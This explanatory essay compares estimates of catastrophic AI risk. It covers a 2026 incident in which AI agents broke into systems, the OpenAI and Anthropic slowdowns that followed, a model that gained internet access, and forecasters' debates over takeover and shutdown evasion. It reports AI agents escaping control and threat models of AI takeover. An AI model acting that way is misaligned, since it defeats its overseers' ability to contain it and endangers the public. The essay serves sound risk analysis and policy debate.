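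The investigation went better. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so outsiders could read an independent account within about two months of the attack.

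The incident also helped change at least one powerful person's mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites it and the acceleration of AI research as his two reasons for now wanting to slow AI development. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

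Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody, did little economic damage and could look like one company's mistake. But he argues that more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei was probably easier to persuade than most executives or politicians would be, since he has worried about AI risk for years. According to Karpf, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to his proposal, but that doesn't commit them to act on it.

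### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had slowed its AI training. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, developers score a model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

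Besides the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites, as a reason for slowing down, early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI might have slowed down less, or not at all, after the break-in alone.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls it has added since, including a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company now monitors all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

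An optimist could rightly see the second pause as a sign that OpenAI had become quicker to stop when something went wrong. But a model still got onto the internet only about a month after the company said it was tightening its research environments. This reason for pessimism matters more in the long run, because stopping after an escape works only while the escaped AI is too weak to do irreversible harm.

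OpenAI has also proposed a more permanent change. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company aspires to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were "a good first step". He wants slowdowns to be predictable, verifiable by outsiders and applied to every leading company. He also wants companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he said still seemed to be missing.

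### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

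Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low but that the true figure would still be far below six weeks. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, the company can use any better methods it has found since November.

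Lifland expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. He predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

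The estimated delay of two to three days gave everybody else, including governments and researchers at other companies, very little extra time. But the delay is an incomplete measure of what Anthropic achieved, because the extra work could also lower the risk by making its next model better aligned or harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Three days is less than 1% of a year, and even the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days is less than a quarter of one.

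Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US doesn't lead China by that much, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Both want to slow down, so they disagree mostly about how long alignment will take and whether China would cooperate.

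Amodei praises the White House for steps toward an AI incident hotline with China. The White House has also backed a plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic has already begun doing this. A hotline and evaluators could help people notice a problem and agree on what happened, but neither forces anyone to stop.

### How much the events of 2026 should change an estimate

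In 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its most valuable work after an incident that hurt nobody, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without a new incident to prompt it. Competition therefore doesn't make every voluntary slowdown impossible. But the companies chose the terms themselves, the pauses were short, and much of the research continued.

Suppose events like these are one and a half times as likely in a world that will eventually respond effectively as in one that won't. Seeing them should then lower David's estimate of the chance of no effective response from 30% to 22%, and his estimate of the overall risk from 28.5% to 21%. Elena's estimates would fall only from 95% to 93% and from 28.5% to 27.8%. The same news would leave them about seven points apart on the overall risk, where they had previously agreed.

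A binding international limit on the speed of AI research would be much stronger evidence. If Elena thought such a limit was 20 times as likely in a world that will respond effectively as in one that won't, seeing one adopted would lower her estimate of the chance of no effective response to 49% and her estimate of the overall risk to about 15%.

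## How the estimates add up to different views of the risk

People who study AI risk differ in the same way as the fictional David and Elena. Four well-known positions cover most of the range. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Christiano sees a substantial but uncertain risk. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects people to lose their influence slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change.

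The table uses different values of the same parameters to represent all four views. The outcome is that humans permanently lose control of their future by 2100, whether or not they die. To fit all four views, the earlier formula needs a second route to this outcome, in which people lose control without a misaligned AI taking it from them. It also needs the chance of an effective response, assumed here to remove all the risk.

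| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano | Duvenaud | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2100 if nobody stops it | 99% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Likely date | 2032* | 2028* | 2035 | 2050 |
| AI is misaligned | 99%* | 60%* | 20% | 20% |
| Misaligned AI takes control | 99%* | 90%* | 50% | 2%* |
| People lose control slowly otherwise | 10% | 10% | 90%* | 5% |
| Effective response in time | 25% | 50% | 10% | 80% |
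| Median delay after AGI | 1 year* | 2 years | 15 years | 60 years* |
| **Total by 2100** | **73%** | **28%** | **74%** | **0.4%** |
| Closest published figure | Over 50% within a decade (Soares) | About 10% within a year | 70–80% by 2100 | None |

An asterisk marks a setting based on something the view's holders have said or written, usually in words rather than numbers. The other settings are inferences from their arguments, and only the bottom row contains their own probabilities.

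In Christiano's column, a 60% chance of misalignment and a 90% chance of control multiply to 54%. A 10% chance of slow loss in the remaining cases raises this to 59%. Multiplying by the 95% chance that AGI arrives and the 50% chance that there is no effective response gives 28%. In the two right-hand columns, some of the danger also falls after 2100.

### The four views

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more definite about what superintelligence would do than about whether anyone will build it. They predict in their book that everyone will die if any group builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

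*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares now sees a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. He also said that this is not inevitable, and that a real escaped AI would probably act faster than the one in the book. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times reporter there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, according to *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). The two men may not disagree, because only Soares gave a deadline. The 25% chance of an effective response in the table is a guess that puts the total between their figures.

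Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto on November 9, 2026 by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

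Christiano gave numbers a week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they do not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that, at full speed, the risk of a takeover given superintelligence is at least 30%. Over three years, he put the risk of a takeover near 50% if AI labs do not take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

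These figures are consistent. A steady 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years, and reaching 50% in that time takes about 21% a year, which fits "significantly more" than 10%. But quoting the 50% without its condition makes Christiano sound much more pessimistic than he is.

Christiano's estimate of how dangerous powerful AI is may have changed little since 2023, when he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. That figure had no deadline, whereas the new one covers three years. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. The comparison is rough, because labs that take no proactive steps might still make some effort to prevent a takeover.

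In August 2025, Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He defined doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is somewhat different from a loss of control, so the match with the table's 74% is approximate. He thinks the risk would be high even if every AI faithfully did what its operator wanted. People without jobs might depend on government payments and have to campaign constantly for a larger share. They would also have to compete for resources with digital minds, which could come to seem more deserving. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then look wasteful when the same resources could support perhaps millions of digital minds.

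Kapoor and colleagues have published no probability, so their column is the most speculative. They would probably object to having a column, since Narayanan and Kapoor consider such probabilities baseless. The column's low settings reflect the earlier essay's claims that people and organizations will mostly stay in control of advanced AI and that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk it discusses.

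In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they criticize people who think superintelligence would remove every obstacle in society. Many AI executives hold that view, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to know how institutions could make trials faster.

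### Which change moves each view most

The next table varies one parameter at a time and holds the others fixed. Each parameter ranges from the lowest to the highest value it has in any of the four views, and the cells show the resulting range of totals.

| Parameter changed | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano | Duvenaud | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 28% | 74% | 0.4% |
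| Whether AGI arrives (80–99%) | 59–73% | 23–29% | 62–77% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Date and delay together | 32–73% | 12–28% | 34–78% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Misalignment (20–99%) | 21–73% | 12–43% | 74–77% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Control if misaligned (2–99%) | 9–73% | 5–30% | 73–75% | 0.4–1.7% |
| Slow loss (5–90%) | 73–74% | 27–45% | 12–74% | 0.4–6% |
| Effective response (10–80%) | 19–88% | 11–50% | 16–74% | 0.4–1.7% |

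Christiano's total and that of Yudkowsky and Soares are both most sensitive to the chance of an effective response. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the chance that misaligned AI takes control matters almost as much, but they could hardly accept a figure of 2% for it while still believing that superintelligence would outthink everyone. Slow loss matters most for Duvenaud and for Kapoor and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues already worry about inequality and concentrated power but think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

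The total risk comes to 73% for Yudkowsky and Soares and 74% for Duvenaud. The totals are this close partly because of the guess of 25% for an effective response, but the reasons behind them would differ whatever that figure was. If researchers could align every AI perfectly, Yudkowsky and Soares's total would fall to 7%, but Duvenaud's would fall only to 73%. If societies could instead guarantee that people never gradually lost their influence, Duvenaud's total would fall to 8%, while Yudkowsky and Soares's would stay at 73%.

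No change to a single setting raises Kapoor and colleagues' risk estimate above 6%, which makes their view look more robust than it is. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* forecasters disagree with that view mainly because they expect AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years. They expect this loop to make AI capable enough to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Anyone who came to believe this would have to change several settings together, because AI would arrive sooner, be harder to align and contain, and leave less time to respond.

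If Kapoor and colleagues adopted Christiano's settings for misalignment, control, response and timing, their total would rise from 0.4% to 23%. None of these changes alone would take it above 1.6%. Because the parameters are multiplied together, a critic who persuaded them to change one at a time would barely affect the total until several had changed.

Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of such a loop seriously and are testing for it. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily verified work and on open-ended work. Christiano, by contrast, was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next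 year at about 10%*. Both findings can be right, because proofs are work that mathematicians can check. If expert reviewers accepted AI agents' papers on open-ended research, that would count more heavily against the slower view than the mathematical results do.

### What each view recommends

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

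MIRI's *Summary* (2026) bases the proposal on much the same prediction as the book, so the case for a halt depends mainly on the chance of misalignment. If that chance fell from 99% to 20% and the table's other settings stayed the same, the risk without any response would drop from 97% to 28%. Most people would still find 28% unacceptable, but slower and closely supervised development would become a serious alternative to a halt.

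How a treaty would be enforced matters too. Soares told his interviewer that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centers if the centers had a real chance of producing superintelligence. Few people who thought the danger unlikely would accept that, even if they would happily sign a treaty.

Christiano's proposal for slowing development is narrower: AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down because its AI seemed dangerous, a rival that had stolen its methods could race ahead.

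Christiano thinks that fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12, so his recommendation depends most on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. If it has a one in three chance of arriving each year, there is an 18% to 33% chance that it arrives before the work is finished. If the yearly chance is 2%, that risk falls to 1% to 2%, and companies could improve their security without a pause. He admits that few people share his view. He also thinks that a pause would probably happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

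**Institutional reform.** Kulveit and colleagues call for research and new forms of governance that protect human influence in the economy, culture and government together. Protecting one at a time might fail. If a government used its power to preserve human jobs, companies that wanted to replace workers could spend their growing wealth on getting the policy reversed. The case for this recommendation depends on the chance of slow loss. Someone who put that chance at 5% would have much less reason to redesign institutions, at least on existential grounds.

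Kapoor and colleagues also want serious institutional reform, but they have more faith in existing institutions, which they see as a source of stability that needs updating. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. Support for reform is therefore a poor guide to how likely a person thinks catastrophe is.

Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense against AI risks. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments could build resilience by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their software before attackers do, and by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials. These measures would also help against attacks that don't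 involve AI.

The same essay argues against relying on nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and competitors can match the leading models within months. If nonproliferation fails, a society that has neglected its other defenses will suffer more. Restrictions can also multiply, since each new model may seem to need more of them.

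A few months would be nearly useless if society needs decades to adapt, but Christiano thinks they could be enough to secure the labs before superintelligence arrives.

The case for resilience depends mainly on the chance that a misaligned AI could take control. Better software in hospitals would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat any human defense. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly could help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

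### Why a low probability can justify large precautions

Someone who accepts the 0.4% in the table could still support expensive precautions, because the possible loss is so large. Suppose half of these catastrophes would kill all eight billion people. Expected deaths would then be 0.2% of eight billion, or 16 million. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 1.6 million lives in expectation. If the measure cost $100 billion, it would cost about $60,000 per life saved, far less than rich countries spend to prevent a death on the road.

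Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. Like Jake Gold, they think forecasters have no sound basis for the probability, and they add that it is uncertain whether a policy would help or do harm, and by how much. They also think a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Uncertainty about whether a measure would lower or raise the risk reduces its expected benefit the most. If the same measure had a 55% chance of lowering the risk by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected benefit would shrink from 1.6 million lives to 160,000. A treaty that gave dangerous power to a few governments might be such a measure. But the argument also applies to open models. If releasing them raised the 0.4% risk by a tenth, the expected loss would be 1.6 million lives, so even someone who thinks a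 takeover very unlikely should want good evidence of large benefits before the models are released.

As with Ross's urn, a low estimate can be an average of two very different possibilities. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a similar case, because the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. Suppose the 0.4% comes from a 2% chance that the risk is really 20% and a 98% chance that it is zero. If governments could find out in time which is true, they would need the most expensive precautions in only one case out of 50.

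Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor more research on risks, early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to oppose any of these measures, though they would consider them far from sufficient.

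## What happened when people who disagreed compared their reasons

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why. It called this an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides barely moved toward each other, though they learned a lot about where they disagreed.

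The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had taken part in the XPT and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous under permanent AI rule would not count, so these estimates are not comparable with Christiano's or Duvenaud's.

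### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the call, both had to summarize the other's position and look for cruxes. Between calls they argued on a private forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

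| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After all this, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group.

Even the concerned group's five-point drop had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

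At the end of the XPT, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their accounts of the opposing view mostly matched what their opponents wrote. This makes it unlikely that the superforecasters didn't know the arguments, as some readers of the results had suspected.

The concerned group's list included the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, which is Soares's objection to Carlsmith's method. The skeptics left this out when they described the concerned view, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The skeptics' own list included the reverse claim, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. They could evidently repeat the arguments about alignment and incentives, but they may not have noticed that the concerned group started from the opposite default.

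### How the organizers measured a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and scored them in two ways.

The value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 20%, because if she expected her estimate to rise, she should already have raised it. A question scores well if both answers are reasonably likely and they lead to very different estimates. The maximum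 score is for learning with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question would get about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

The same rule means that a consistent skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. If they thought the chance was higher, their estimate would already have to be above 0.1%.

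The other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's estimates should be once they know the answer to a question. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points (both names are pseudonyms). The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world.

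| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the scoring method combines into 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points. (A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives 1.0, but their score uses a logarithmic scale.) This was one of the best questions anybody found, and Blake and Yael were the median pair out of 121.

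Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael becomes a little less worried, not from both people moving toward the middle. If METR does find them, the two will disagree more than before.

That question is much more pressing than it was in 2023, when the median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The agents that METR assessed in early 2026 could not yet make a rogue deployment hard to shut down, so on that evidence the answer was still no. But METR expected this to become easier for agents within months, so the skeptics' 1% chance of a yes looks too low. The median skeptic had said that a yes would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

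### What would change each side's mind

The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk by 2100, depending on what happens by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
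| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| METR finds the abilities above | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

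The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. The skeptics wanted to know whether anything would be able to kill everyone, and whether AI would seek power in practice and not only in theory. A breakthrough in alignment would greatly change the concerned group's estimate but leave the median skeptic's unchanged, because the skeptics had never thought misalignment was likely to end in extinction.

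Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in either group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI before deployment. People disagreed about both the likelihood and the implications of explosive growth, defined as more than 15% worldwide in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave it a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%. Across both groups, ten people said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

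But people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after two AI disasters with a rising death toll was 37% when they had about ten minutes to consider the scenario, and 17% when they had about an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any disaster. They also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their views, yet several changed their estimates during the project because of policy. The median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, but when AI did so in 2026, it seems to have made Christiano more worried.

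### Pace, eventual risk and the choice of outcome

The two groups agreed about how capable AI is likely to become, although people often assume this divides them. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

The organizers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and hold at least as much power over them as humans held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Not everyone regarded displacement as bad.

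The skeptics gave several reasons for a delay of centuries. AI that can do 95% of cognitive work may still need people for the rest, much as self-driving cars kept struggling with rare situations. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Powerful AI might also exist but not be widely used, because it cost too much or because societies chose not to use it. The median skeptic gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. These answers date from 2023, and superforecasters have since moved their forecasts of AGI much earlier, so 2450 may no longer reflect their views.

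Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes human extinction, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level, or lowers average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians don't have to add up. The skeptics' figures for the three periods come to almost 40%.)

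The two groups' estimates over a thousand years, 40% and 30%, are much closer than their original estimates, which differed by a factor of 250. But the organizers had both extended the deadline and counted outcomes much milder than extinction. The figures therefore only partly support the conclusion that the groups, like Ana and Ben, agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree only about how soon the danger comes.

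The ratios between the two groups' estimates show roughly how much each change narrowed the gap. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Switching to the broader set of outcomes by the same date cut the ratio to 4.6, a factor of about 36. Extending the deadline to 3023 then cut it to 1.3, a further factor of 3.5. Making the changes in the other order might give different factors, but this can't be checked because participants gave no thousand-year figure for extinction alone.

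The skeptics may therefore expect AI to make many people miserable, or to kill billions, and still think humanity will almost certainly survive. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. But the skeptics gave a higher chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a severe fall in well-being, at 4% against the concerned group's 2%. Such harms short of extinction could account for much of the groups' agreement over a thousand years.

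Pace still matters a lot. Within the broader set of outcomes, the concerned group placed nearly all of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics placed most of theirs later. If the skeptics are right about the timing, people have generations to respond.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) suggests a similar explanation for disagreements in public debate. It used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, who include many prominent AI researchers, and sorted each premise by whether it concerned current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the published range, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about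 how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

The method covers only what guests said on air, which may not be what convinced them. But its findings fit what the forecasters said about their values. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one skeptic wrote. Another thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies.

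### Two outlooks among AI experts

The skeptics in the institute's project had studied the case for AI risk at length. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that most AI researchers have not. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

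Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that developers can always switch them off and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted AGI to arrive later. The clusters still overlapped, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

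Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, and it is central to the pessimists' case. People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

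Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some respondents, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risk was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry could come first. Safety researchers both know the terms and worry about the risk, so including them would produce some correlation even if reading never changed anybody's mind. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program where Field did the research.

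Field also directly tested whether reading changes opinions, by giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth, for comparison, was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test. In a stronger test, the institute's skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

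### An evening at Harvard

One audience did change its estimates after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised common counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times.

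The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose by six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to change their answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
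|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The attendees had chosen to come to an event about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate beforehand was already 50%, ten times what AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some of that difference comes from the wording, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, though they answered anonymously. Nobody asked them again weeks later, so the study doesn't show whether their views lasted.

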